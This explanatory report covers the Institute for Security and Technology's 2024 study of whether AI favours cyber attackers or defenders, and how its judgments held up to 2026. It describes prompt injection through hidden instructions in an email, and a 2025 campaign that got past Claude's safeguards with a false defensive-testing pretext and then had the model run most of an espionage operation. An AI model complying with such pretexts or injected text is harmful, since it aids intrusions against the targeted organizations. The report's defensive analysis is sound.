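# The Institute for Security and Technology on AI and cybersecurity

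## The institute and the question behind its 2024 study

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a US nonprofit think tank that works on the security risks of new technology. It brings policymakers, engineers and company executives together in working groups, then publishes recommendations and argues for them in Washington and abroad. Its subjects range from nuclear crisis communications to the protection of AI laboratories. Its best-known cybersecurity project is the Ransomware Task Force.

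IST formed that group in late 2020 to deal with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's files until the victim pays. The founding members IST announced included Microsoft, McAfee, Rapid7 and the Cyber Threat Alliance. According to Security Magazine, the group's recommendations included a joint ransomware task force inside the US government. Congress called for such a body in a March 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Jen Easterly, then director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, announced its formation at an IST event on May 20, 2022, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Announces Joint Ransomware Task Force* (2022). CISA and the FBI would lead it together. In a post reproduced in The Record's *US agencies announce initiatives to crack down on ransomware*, Easterly thanked the IST group for its partnership. Her thanks indicate that the institute is close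 to the officials it advises, though they don't prove that its recommendation produced the law.

The Institute for Security and Technology introduced two new centers in an announcement last updated on September 10, 2026. The Center for Advancing Cybersecurity houses the Ransomware Task Force and a coalition to defend schools, along with a 100-day "sprint" in autumn 2026 to help water, power and emergency services that cannot defend themselves well. The Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability includes the institute's nuclear work. Artificial intelligence is a third portfolio, with projects on chip export controls, reducing the risks of AI models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

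The concern for weakly defended organizations is older than the center. Early in 2025, Megan Stifel, then IST's chief strategy officer, named protecting "target rich, cyber poor" entities as a priority in *Cyber policy experts join IST's Future of Digital Security team*. One project, UnDisruptable27, starts from the estimate that a hospital can go about four hours without water. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* describes the project as looking for physical changes, such as "circuit breakers" for water pressure, that limit the damage from an attack no matter how poor the utility's computer security is. This is rather different from giving the utility better software, which matters for the question IST took up in 2024.

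### The offense-defense balance

The question behind the institute's 2024 study was whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Security researchers call this the offense-defense balance, meaning whether attacking computer systems is easier than protecting them at a given time and cost. Rohlf (2024), in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, summed up the usual view as a general imbalance between costly defense and cheap offense. A new tool can shift the balance, and it can differ between a bank and a village waterworks in the same year.

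The common explanation for the imbalance is the defender's dilemma, the saying that a defender must succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once. In the IST study, *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, Tang, Saade and Kelly (2024) noted that this is at odds with ordinary military thinking, in which an attacker must heavily outnumber a well-entrenched defender.

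The reasons are partly historical. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance*, a February 2024 policy paper, traces them to an internet whose designers wanted data to arrive reliably and gave little thought to who was sending it. Later engineers added many layers of software, each of which brought vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use. As a company grows, so does its attack surface, all the points where an outsider could try to enter. Its staff must watch all of them, while an attacker can pick one target and wait for a mistake. Attackers can also keep a flaw secret. A zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed, can stay useful for years.

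Some practitioners reject the saying. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, pointed out that an intruder who gets in still has to explore the network, reach something valuable and take or damage it, and that each step leaves traces. The defender needs to notice only one trace to start a response. On this view, a larger intrusion is more likely to be discovered, because every additional machine offers another chance to detect it. Bianco (2021), in *Five Lies and a Truth*, went further and called the dilemma harmful, a wrong premise that leads to bad decisions and demoralized staff.

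A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the two sides' disagreement. Suppose a company has 100 points of entry and each withstands attack 99% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, all 100 hold with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker gets in 63% of the time. Now suppose the attacker needs seven more steps, each with an 80% chance of going unnoticed. All seven go unnoticed with probability 0.8^7, or about 21%, so the attacker gets in and finishes unnoticed in about 13% of attempts. If poor monitoring raises each step's chance of going unnoticed to 98%, the attacker finishes unnoticed in about 55% of attempts.

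So the objection holds only for organizations that can see what happens on their own networks and act on it quickly. Bejtlich conceded that detection depends on visibility, which security teams often don't control because other departments own the machines. Organizations with no security team are even worse off. Google observed that most of the millions of organizations worth attacking have no IT staff, and for them the old saying remains fairly accurate. Tang and colleagues acknowledged the dispute in a sentence but kept the dilemma as their starting point, reasoning that the defender's work is hard either way.

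### Google's case for a reversal

Google's paper is the main statement of the optimistic view that IST set out to examine. In it, Google argues that AI offers the best opportunity yet to reverse the defender's dilemma, because it would help people understand and simplify the complicated systems in which vulnerabilities arise and would supply security expertise to organizations that have none.

The argument about the balance between attackers and defenders depends mostly on the second change. Google reasoned that every attacker already has some skill, while many defenders have almost none. Early studies of AI in the workplace suggested that novices gain more from it than experts do. If the same is true in security, a tool available to everyone should raise the average skill of defenders more than that of attackers.

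Google made a similar argument about finding flaws. One person can discover a zero-day and keep it private. If AI can search code more thoroughly than people, software makers could find such flaws first, fix them before release and eventually remove whole classes of error. Google acknowledged that attackers can use the same system to find vulnerabilities, and that without careful steering the result might be another arms race, but it expected defenders to benefit more.

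The paper's evidence comes largely from Google's own operations. Its Gemini model fixed 15% of the bugs that one set of its testing tools had found, which meant hundreds of repairs. Generative AI saved its incident analysts 51% of their time on written output. A small text-processing model improved Gmail's spam detection by 38%. These are real gains for defenders, but a shift in the balance also depends on what attackers gain. On that, Google had only the observation that attackers' use of AI in break-ins was still limited, mostly to deceiving people. Google also sells security products, and the paper asks governments not to restrict AI in critical infrastructure and not to let users opt out of AI security functions.

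An organization without IT staff also has nobody to install an AI security tool or act on its warnings. Google's answer was to build the protection into devices, browsers and cloud services, so that small organizations would not have to buy it separately. That is plausible for an office laptop, but it is less clear that the protection would reach the aging computers that run a town's pumps.

Google's paper claims that defenders could never match the speed of an attack before AI. MalwareTech, the security researcher who stopped WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread by itself in 2017, disagrees. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that self-spreading attacks are years old and that familiar defenses that need no AI prevent even the fastest of them. If that is right, an organization's trouble may come less from lacking AI than from not taking basic security measures.

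### What "home field" means

Tang and colleagues called the optimistic view the "home field" advantage. Defenders own their systems, so they can record what normal activity looks like, and they hold information that an outsider has to discover. Steve Kelly, a co-author and then IST's chief trust officer, reasoned in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2024) that AI runs on data and defenders typically have more of it. Kelly also warned that organizations that fail to use the advantage would soon fall behind sophisticated attackers.

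A company has records of its own network, while a large security vendor has records from hundreds or thousands of customers and can train a model on all of them at once. Google was writing about the vendors' pooled data when it said defenders had an advantage. It called that advantage "tenuous" and fragile because some attackers will have better models than a given defender and others may steal or corrupt the defender's model. A small utility that keeps few records gets little advantage from its own data, but it can benefit from a vendor's if it can pay. Kelly likewise said that cybersecurity from 2025 on would not be a do-it-yourself job and that plenty of capable vendors were ready to help.

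### How IST made the study

The study, published in October 2024, concluded that AI gives defenders a significant advantage in the near term. The reliability of that conclusion depends on the study's methods.

Tang and colleagues began with two documents as background on how attackers and defenders were starting to use AI in practice. These were the Aspen Institute's January 2024 report, *Envisioning Cyber Futures with A.I.*, and IST's own *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*, which Louie Kangeter wrote in June 2024. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* examines the malicious use of AI and how to reduce that risk across a system's life cycle when developers release models with varying degrees of openness.

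A second IST text, *Decrypting Iran's AI-Enhanced Operations in Cyberspace*, is a September 26, 2024 blog post by Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Tiffany Saade. Saade also co-wrote the study. The post supports a narrower point about what happens after a theft. A foreign intelligence service or a ransomware gang can use AI to translate and sift stolen files, work out what they are worth, and decide how to exploit the victim and its staff further. A large volume of stolen data used to offer some protection because somebody had to read it. Both texts came from IST, so they show how its thinking developed more than they independently confirm it.

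The literature did not go far enough. Jennifer Tang recalled in the Institute for Security and Technology interview that at the outset the team could find nothing that directly addressed its question, which is why it turned to practitioners. IST surveyed and interviewed established companies, startups, consultancies and threat researchers. It did so under the Chatham House rule, which lets an author use what people say without identifying them. There were four core questions:

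- How does your organization use AI to improve security for itself or its clients? (Follow-up questions covered specific tools, and whether the approach had changed over the past couple of years.)
- From your first-hand vantage point, is malicious use of AI changing the threats you see?
- What is your outlook for AI in cyber defense?
- What is your outlook for AI in cyber offense?

The answers led the authors back to the literature, which had grown considerably in the meantime, and the new reading prompted more interviews. Tang said that the two kinds of source "validated one another". For example, interviews about the successes and limits of AI coding assistants were consistent with a Stanford study of how people who write code with AI can produce less secure software.

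This was a reasonable way to study a fast-moving subject. Practitioners see things months before anyone publishes them, and anonymity lets them admit to failures their employers would rather keep private. Such a study can establish that certain uses of AI exist, explain how they work, and record what informed people expect.

The study cannot establish how common those uses are. In describing their method, Tang and colleagues do not say how many people they interviewed, how they chose them, or how many declined. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a finding reflects five conversations or fifty, or whether the optimism came mainly from firms with AI products to sell. The agreement between the interviews and the literature is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the interviews helped determine what the authors looked for.

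The choice of respondents matters more, I would say, than their number, if a report may be allowed an opinion.

The four groups that IST approached mostly sell, build or study security. They do not include water utilities, rural hospitals or school districts, where the defender's dilemma comes closest to being true. The first question assumes that an organization already uses AI for security. The second covers what respondents have seen themselves, but skilled intruders try to avoid detection. The other two call for forecasts. The study's conclusion about the balance between attackers and defenders is therefore expert judgment about well-equipped defenders, without a measurement of attackers' gains for comparison.

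Google.org, the philanthropic arm of Google, paid for the study through its Digital Futures Project, as IST disclosed in the acknowledgments. The study's introduction quotes Google's February paper for the optimistic view, so the funder's parent company had a commercial and a public stake in the answer. Nothing in it indicates that Google shaped the conclusions, and the study includes many warnings about attackers. Technology companies regularly support the institute. Its named 2025 donors include Amazon's cloud business AWS, Meta, Microsoft and the security firm Zscaler, alongside foundations and several governments.

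## The October 2024 report and its seven recommendations

One of the study's two central judgments is that AI would give defenders a significant near-term advantage. Tang and colleagues expected this to be especially true for organizations that adopt AI early and use their home-field advantage. They also judged that, as of October 2024, AI was adding speed, scale and completeness to familiar work but had not yet given either side new capabilities.

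The two judgments are consistent. Much of a defender's trouble is that a large organization has more code, alerts and devices than its staff can check, so a technology that only makes familiar work faster can still help a great deal. The authors thought that only the most sophisticated state attackers were keeping pace, although they conceded that any ransomware gang could use AI to write convincing phishing messages. They called the longer-term outlook uncertain, and possibly "dismal" for poorly defended organizations. In the Institute for Security and Technology's November 2024 interview, Kelly extended the forecast to the "short- to mid-term". Neither he nor the study specified a number of years.

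The report bases these judgments on five premises and notes that the tense of each one indicates its time frame. AI "has revolutionized" content analysis, "challenges" authentication and "is supercharging" attackers' reconnaissance. It "will make" software vastly more secure and "will revolutionize" security operations. These tenses are a little awkward for the main conclusion, because the two premises most favorable to defenders are forecasts, while the two most favorable to attackers describe the present.

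### Content analysis

Content analysis here means searching, translating and summarizing large amounts of material. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are good at this, and defenders use them to study who is attacking whom and how. For example, a model can collect posts from criminal forums in many languages, label them and pick out the few that concern a particular company, which saves analysts hours of reading.

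Attackers also have too much to read. Suppose a manufacturer gives its staff an AI search tool that covers a million internal documents. The tool first builds an index so it can find passages by meaning as well as by exact words. When an employee asks what the company pays for mileage, the tool retrieves the relevant passages and a language model writes a short answer from them.

Now suppose a ransomware group steals the same million documents and uses the same kind of tool to find out which files would embarrass the company, how much its insurance would pay and which employees the group could pressure. At 30 seconds per document, one person would need about 8,300 hours to skim everything, or roughly four years of full-time work. The tool needs a small fraction of that time. It also removes the language barrier. In an example from SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware*, a Russian-speaking criminal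 might not recognize a file named "Fatura" as a Turkish invoice, but a model would.

The technology is the same, but mistakes matter less to the thieves. An employee needs the right mileage rate, whereas the thieves can tolerate a tool that misses half the valuable files, because a few damaging ones are enough to support a demand.

An intruder who takes over an employee's account may not need a separate tool, because they can query the company's own search assistant, which has already indexed everything. **Recommendation A** is that organizations protect sensitive data from this kind of analysis by encrypting it, requiring more than a password at login, and letting each account open only the files its owner needs. The last measure would probably help the manufacturer most, because a hijacked account in the shipping department could not retrieve the insurance policy. Encryption prevents a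 thief who copies files without the keys from reading them, but it does little against an intruder who has logged in as someone entitled to read them.

The evidence that criminals were already doing this was thin. Tang and colleagues cited *Cybercriminals and AI* (2024), in which the security firm Intel 471 reported that one criminal claimed to search stolen data with Llama, Meta's language model. They also reasoned from earlier campaigns, such as the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange attacks, that intruders with thousands of victims need help choosing among them before somebody notices the intrusion. The inference is sound, since the tool needs no modification for criminal use, but "has revolutionized" was strong wording given the evidence.

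### Authentication and deepfakes

The second premise concerns how people and computers verify who they are communicating with. Attackers gain more here. In the study's most striking case, a finance worker joined a video call in which his chief financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). Fortune (2024) identified the company as the design firm Arup and put the loss at $25.6 million over 15 transfers. In another case, malicious software called GoldPickaxe collected face scans and identity documents from iPhone users, which thieves used with face-editing tools to get into bank accounts.

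AI also improves phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to obtain a password or a payment. Poor grammar used to give many of these messages away. To show how easily AI text passes for human, the report cites *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), a study of 4,600 people. Participants in the main experiments correctly identified whether a person or AI had written a text only 50 to 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But the texts were personal profiles of the kind people post on dating, job and lodging sites. A phishing email contains other clues, such as a strange link or an unusual request for money.

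The study by Tang and colleagues wrongly cites Zscaler as reporting a 58% increase in AI-enabled phishing in 2024. Zscaler (2024) reported a 58.2% increase in all phishing in 2023, without isolating the part due to AI. A year later, Zscaler (2025) reported a 20% fall in global phishing volume, though with more carefully targeted attacks.

AI gives defenders better email filters. Large email providers analyze a message's wording together with technical signs, such as the sender's domain registration. The report acknowledged that many people use email services without such protection and made three recommendations.

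**Recommendation B** is to supplement watermarking, which places a hidden marker in AI-generated media. A capable adversary can remove the marker, so the recommendation also calls for platforms to detect fakes and adopt content provenance. With provenance, a camera or editing program attaches a tamper-resistant record of where a file came from and how people have changed it, though a genuine file can still mislead. These measures may not have helped the Arup employee, because the criminals were on a live call and had no reason to label their fakes.

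**Recommendation C** is to modernize authentication. People usually prove their identity with something they know, something they are or something they have. AI weakens the first two because it can find the answers to security questions in leaked data and imitate faces and voices. The report therefore favors a physical device, such as a security key or phone, that uses the FIDO2 standard.

The device holds a secret key that never leaves it. When the user logs in, the website sends a fresh challenge, and the device signs it in a way that is valid only for that website's address. The method is phishing-resistant because nothing the device produces for a fake site works on the real one. A one-time code lacks this protection, because the user can type it into a fake site and a criminal can quickly pass it on to the real one.

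The report also called for digital driver's licenses to work for online identity checks, and for a way for people who lose their devices to prove who they are in person, perhaps at a motor vehicle office or post office. These measures protect accounts, but they would not have stopped the Arup fraud, because the employee made the transfers himself. He discovered the deception when he checked with the head office in Britain, after the money had gone. Requiring that check before any large transfer would have taken very little effort.

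**Recommendation D** is to educate the public about deepfakes. The study's own evidence suggests that teaching people to spot AI text by eye is unlikely to achieve much. Jakesch and colleagues found that participants were 51.6% accurate when paid for correct answers and 51.2% accurate when given immediate feedback. Teaching people to confirm a request through another channel might achieve more. Tang and colleagues accepted that awareness was not enough and asked platforms to flag deceptive content.

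### Software security

The third premise is that AI will make software vastly more secure. The first reason is again the volume of work. Windows 11 has about 50 million lines of code, far more than one person could review in a career. AI can search code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. It can also help with fuzz testing, which feeds software random input to make it crash and expose hidden faults. AI can also translate old code from C and C++, in which memory errors are common, into safer languages such as Rust. Converting something as large as an operating system by hand might take hundreds of programmers years.

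The study's main evidence on finding flaws was a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in August 2024. According to the study, contestants found 22 vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, one of them a zero-day, and automatically patched 15. But according to DARPA (2024), the organizers had planted the 22 flaws in versions of five real projects, and the zero-day, in the database program SQLite3, was a separate discovery. Nearly 40 competing systems therefore found only one flaw that had not been planted. The contest was good evidence that AI could find and repair flaws under test conditions, but much weaker evidence that it could do so with unknown ones. In the 2025 final, however, teams found 18 zero-days, according to DARPA.

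Attackers can run the same searches. A company that keeps its source code private has an advantage over them because it can examine the code directly. Defenders of open-source software lack this advantage because anyone can read the code, so they have to find a flaw before attackers do and get the repair to every user.

AI can also add flaws when it writes code. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave programming tasks to 47 people, 33 of whom had an AI assistant. The assisted group wrote insecure solutions more often on four of five tasks, and its members were more likely to believe their code was secure. About 85% of participants were students, and the assistant used Codex, an early OpenAI model. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a milder result from an experiment with C programmers, in which the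 assisted group produced 10% more security bugs.

Tang and colleagues suggested that AI's repairs might far outweigh the bugs it introduces, but said the matter needed more research. The similarly cautious **Recommendation E** is for software makers to combine AI with human review and to start where failure does little harm. Fuzz testing is a good example, because a poor result from the model means only a failed test. One respondent warned against putting AI-written code into firewalls or the core of an operating system.

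### Security operations

Security operations is the daily work of watching a network for trouble. Large organizations do it from a security operations center, where junior analysts sort through alerts and pass the serious ones to more experienced colleagues. These analysts should have the advantage of knowing their own network better than an attacker does, but they often have too many alerts to use it.

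AI can summarize cases, identify malicious code, and answer plain-English questions that would otherwise require a database query. It can also keep an inventory of the network, including unpatched machines and unauthorized devices.

The evidence for this fourth premise is mostly what IST's survey respondents said about their own tools, and includes no measurements of attacks stopped or time saved. One respondent, at a global cybersecurity company, said of its AI assistant that "some summaries are fantastic, some good, some are junk". The company used language models to connect fixed steps and did not let them choose their own actions or respond to attacks automatically. Respondents expected AI to take over much of junior analysts' work, but Tang and colleagues thought a fully automated analyst was still a few years away.

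A defender's own AI gives attackers a new target. They can corrupt the data a model learns from, or hide instructions in text the model will read, which is called prompt injection. A malicious email, for example, might contain hidden words telling a security assistant to classify it as harmless. **Recommendation F** is to integrate AI into security work while protecting the models. Organizations should control the data their models use, test the models with mock attacks, and leave difficult decisions to people.

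To show the danger, the report cited research from the think tank RAND on more than 30 ways of attacking AI models. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote that research, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the 38 methods are ways to steal model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Such theft is a serious matter for an AI developer, but a hospital that rents a security tool has more reason to worry about prompt injection.

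### Reconnaissance

Before breaking in, attackers study the organization and its staff and probe its machines for weaknesses. The fifth premise is that AI is making both kinds of reconnaissance much more effective.

The study had direct evidence on the first kind. It drew on Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), in which Microsoft and OpenAI described how known groups linked to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China were using language models. The North Korean group looked for defense organizations and consulted public lists of vulnerabilities, and one Chinese group researched companies and security tools. But Intel 471 noted that Microsoft had detected no significant attacks by these groups using the models, and OpenAI thought GPT-4 added little to what attackers could already do with ordinary tools. These findings support the judgment that AI had not yet unlocked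 new capabilities, but they are less convincing as evidence of supercharging.

The report acknowledges that it has less evidence on technical probing. Its example is a series of attacks in July 2024 on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage staff and business processes. But The Record's *Critical ServiceNow vulnerabilities being targeted by hackers, cyber agency warns* does not mention AI, and the security firm Imperva spoke there only of "automated tools". ServiceNow had released patches in May and June, before the reported attacks, but some victims did not know a patch existed, so their immediate problem was missed maintenance.

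Defenders can use AI to map their own attack surface and fix the weaknesses they find. Tang and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would be faster. **Recommendation G** is to expose as little as possible to the internet and to make critical systems almost invisible from outside.

The recommendation includes two older ideas. Under zero trust, a computer gets no special privileges for being inside the organization's network, and each request for access is checked. Network segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the connections between them. At a water utility, the most important connection is between the office network and the utility's operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps. If the two are properly separated, an intruder who gets into the billing office's email has no direct route to the pumps.

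### Who would have to act

The seven recommendations make very different demands. The last two columns of this table are an assessment of what each would require in practice.

| Recommendation | Who would act | Need for government | What a small organization would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Protect sensitive data | Every organization | Low | Someone to sort files and set permissions |
| B. Supplement watermarking | AI developers, platforms, standards bodies | Moderate, to encourage common standards | Very little |
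| C. Modernize authentication | Organizations, identity offices, standards bodies | High for digital licenses and in-person recovery | Security keys and help with setup |
| D. Educate society | Platforms and whoever runs the campaigns | Moderate, probably as a funder | Staff time |
| E. Combine people and AI in coding | Software makers | Low | Very little, unless it writes software |
| F. Use AI in security operations | Security teams and vendors | Low | A security team or a paid vendor |
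| G. Minimize the attack surface | Network owners | Low in principle, higher for public utilities without money | Network engineers, equipment and possibly downtime |

Only Recommendation C is addressed directly to government. Federal agencies and state officials would work with industry coalitions and standards bodies to develop in-person identity recovery. None of the seven recommendations has a deadline, a cost estimate or a source of funding, which makes it hard to hold anyone to them.

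Much of the advice is worth following even if the forecast advantage for defenders never appears. Encryption, limited permissions, security keys and segmentation were good practice before chatbots existed, and Tang and colleagues said that phishing-resistant methods had been in wide use for over a decade. Yet many organizations still lack these measures. For a small utility, the likely reason is a shortage of money and staff, which the recommendations do not provide.

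Like Google, the report expresses hope that AI will help close this gap by giving small and medium-sized businesses expertise they lack. One respondent called AI a potential "suit of armor" for people without experience. Such expertise is of limited use to a utility that needs an engineer and a planned shutdown to change its control system.

More secure software would help such a utility only if somebody installs the updates and industrial equipment suppliers take part. In 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that efforts to connect the teams from DARPA's contest with infrastructure operators and their vendors "remain nascent".

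## How the 2024 judgments held up in 2025 and 2026

Besides its five premises, the 2024 study includes a "watch list" of developments that Tang and colleagues considered important but were not ready to analyze fully. The contents page lists four: weaponized agentic AI, code deobfuscation, malware that changes its form, and network obfuscation. They offered the list as a conversation starter, so judging it on every detail would be unfair, but the passages on agents and malware came close to what happened over the next two years.

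### The watch list

Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools and deciding what to do next. It can help both defenders and attackers. A defender's agent could detect unusual activity and contain a break-in with little supervision, at least where a mistake would do little harm. Tang and colleagues thought it plausible that attackers would use agents to run an entire operation, from studying the target to keeping their role deniable. They also imagined groups of agents that would train one another to write and hide malware, improving with each round.

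Code obfuscation rewrites a program so that it works as before but is hard to read. Companies do this to protect their intellectual property, and criminals do it to get malware past security software. Deobfuscation reverses the process, which helps defenders find out what a suspicious program does but can also help attackers study a legitimate one. In 2024, some experts thought AI models lacked the accuracy and suitable training data to deobfuscate code well, while others already found ChatGPT useful on malicious scripts. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expected AI to speed up this kind of work for both sides, so it may not change the balance much.

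Polymorphic malware alters its own code so that security software looking for known patterns does not recognize the next copy. The study described two prototypes. BlackMamba used a language model to rewrite its keystroke-recording component each time it ran, and it got past a leading security product. DeepLocker hid inside ordinary software and did nothing until an AI model recognized the intended victim.

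Malware that could change its own code was already common. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) reports that up to 94% of the malicious programs defenders discovered by 2018 could do this. Tang and colleagues found no evidence that criminals were widely using AI to make malware, although one respondent would have been "shocked" if nobody was. By June 2026, at least one attacker was using AI to refine it. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an attacker who built a testing laboratory with several AI agents. The agents collected techniques from published security research, tried them against different security products and reported the results. This is fairly close to the feedback loop IST had imagined, though GAO does not describe the agents as training one another.

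Network obfuscation hides what is on a network or where its traffic comes from. A company can use it to make its machines harder to find. Attackers use it to make a foreign attack appear domestic, by routing their traffic through hacked home routers or rented cloud servers. Tang and colleagues predicted, in a passage they called "somewhat speculative", that attackers would soon use AI to run these hidden networks and that defenders would use AI to uncover them.

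This is the only item on the list that IST wrote a report about in 2025. That February, Steve Kelly and Tiffany Saade, two of the study's three authors, proposed a consortium to deter abuse of American cloud services. The US Commerce Department had proposed a rule in 2024 that could require every US provider of rented computing infrastructure to run a program against such abuse. Kelly and Saade suggested that providers do this together, using AI and techniques that protect customers' privacy.

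### The Claude espionage campaign

The prediction about agents mostly came true within a year. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that had misused Claude, the company's own AI model. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group got around Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

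The attackers targeted about 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), and Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

If the 80 to 90% refers to labor, people did the other 10 to 20%, and the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, provided the human part did not become a bottleneck. But the percentage comes from Anthropic and depends on how one divides an operation into tasks. The campaign also fell slightly short of what IST had described, because people still took part.

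The GTG-1002 campaign is stronger evidence against another of the study's assumptions. Tang and colleagues thought that the advantage of moving first lay "squarely" with Western and like-minded governments and technology firms, but GTG-1002 used a Western firm's product. Building a capable model first does not give defenders much of a lead if attackers can open an account to use it.

In May 2025, Andrew Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considered "defense in depth", the practice of placing several barriers between an attacker and anything valuable, promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he was warning that it could break down against attackers who adapt and work at large scale.

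Suppose, for illustration, that three independent barriers each stop 90% of attempts, so one attempt in a thousand gets through. The defender has about a 97% chance of stopping all of 30 attempts, but about ten out of 10,000 will succeed. An agent that learns from its failures should do better still, because its attempts are no longer independent.

### Faster attacks or new ones

IST had also judged that AI was speeding up familiar work without yet creating new capabilities. Two years later, most observers of real attacks still said much the same. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reported that research from around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 pointed to attackers using familiar methods faster and at greater scale.

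Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to a similar conclusion that autumn. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks, which security professionals had designed for mock attacks, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the agency found that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and it said the tools did not let a typical attacker do anything that was previously out of reach.

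Google's June 2026 testimony about a zero-day that criminals had developed with AI complicates this. A zero-day is new by definition, but skilled people were finding them long before language models. So whether AI has created a "new capability" depends on whether the capability must be new to the world or only to the person using it.

The second kind of novelty matters more to most victims. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used stolen login details to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. The method was not new, but AI let one unskilled person use it widely.

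The 2024 study's view that only the most sophisticated state attackers were keeping pace has held up worst. By late 2026, ordinary criminals could achieve much of the same speed with cheap models and ready-made frameworks.

The judgment about novelty may not last much longer either. On December 1, 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organizations to reconsider their risk. Two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking ability. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the network had no planted flaw, unlike the software in DARPA's 2024 contest. Success on a test network may not carry over to a working company's network. The NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet, which is essentially IST's Recommendation G,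 and to install security patches within hours.

### More flaws found than fixed

The number of known software flaws offers a more measurable test of the premise that AI would make software "vastly more secure". The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which keeps the standard public list of these flaws, published 48,185 records in 2025. That was the most in any year until then, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's annual report. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

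A steady share sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the totals:

- In 2025, 1.4% of 48,185 is about 675 exploited flaws, or just under two a day.
- In the first ten and a half months of 2026, 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, or more than four a day.

Attackers were therefore using about twice as many different flaws, even though each flaw was no more likely to be exploited. A security team cannot tell in advance which 1.4% will be exploited, so it also has twice as many reports to sort through.

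These figures do not show that software became less secure. Many of the flaws had probably existed for years, and developers can fix a flaw only after someone finds it. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that large technology companies were repairing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the discoveries. That is hard to reconcile with a steady 1.4%, unless the two measure different things. For example, the number of different flaws that attackers use can double without the number of attacks doubling.

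The weak point is repairing the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by AI, and VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is about 4% fixed. Some of the reports may have been recent, and a ledger can lag behind actual repairs, but AI was still clearly finding flaws much faster than maintainers were fixing them.

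In May 2025, Lohn thought AI would probably make software and networks harder to attack, as long as defenders could keep up with newly discovered vulnerabilities. He warned that they already struggled to install updates, because many require a restart and some downtime. He recommended funding ways to patch systems while they run. IST's premise covered finding and writing repairs but dealt much less with installing them.

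In April 2025 a contract problem with the Department of Homeland Security almost shut down the CVE program, which maintains the shared list of software flaws. IST responded that October with *CVE at a Crossroads*, by Nick Leiserson, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, which proposed a global catalog with an independent board and money from more than one government. The paper may be IST's most practical contribution to the repair problem in 2025, since defenders need common names for flaws to coordinate repairs.

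### Four other verdicts

Four other American institutions examined the balance between attackers and defenders after IST did. Lohn collected arguments from the literature for CSET and considered how better AI would strengthen or weaken each one. Caleb Withers wrote on the question for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a rapid consultation of experts, was published in June 2026. GAO, which reported in November, reviewed literature, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts.

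| Assessment | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues (IST, October 2024) | Significant near-term advantage for defenders, with an uncertain outlook after that | Defenders know their own systems and adopt AI first |
| Lohn (CSET, May 2025) | No single answer | AI does routine defensive work reliably, and repairs keep pace with discoveries |
| Withers (CNAS, September 2025) | AI has helped defenders so far, but this may reverse | The cost of running the best models, full automation of attacks, and who can tolerate errors |
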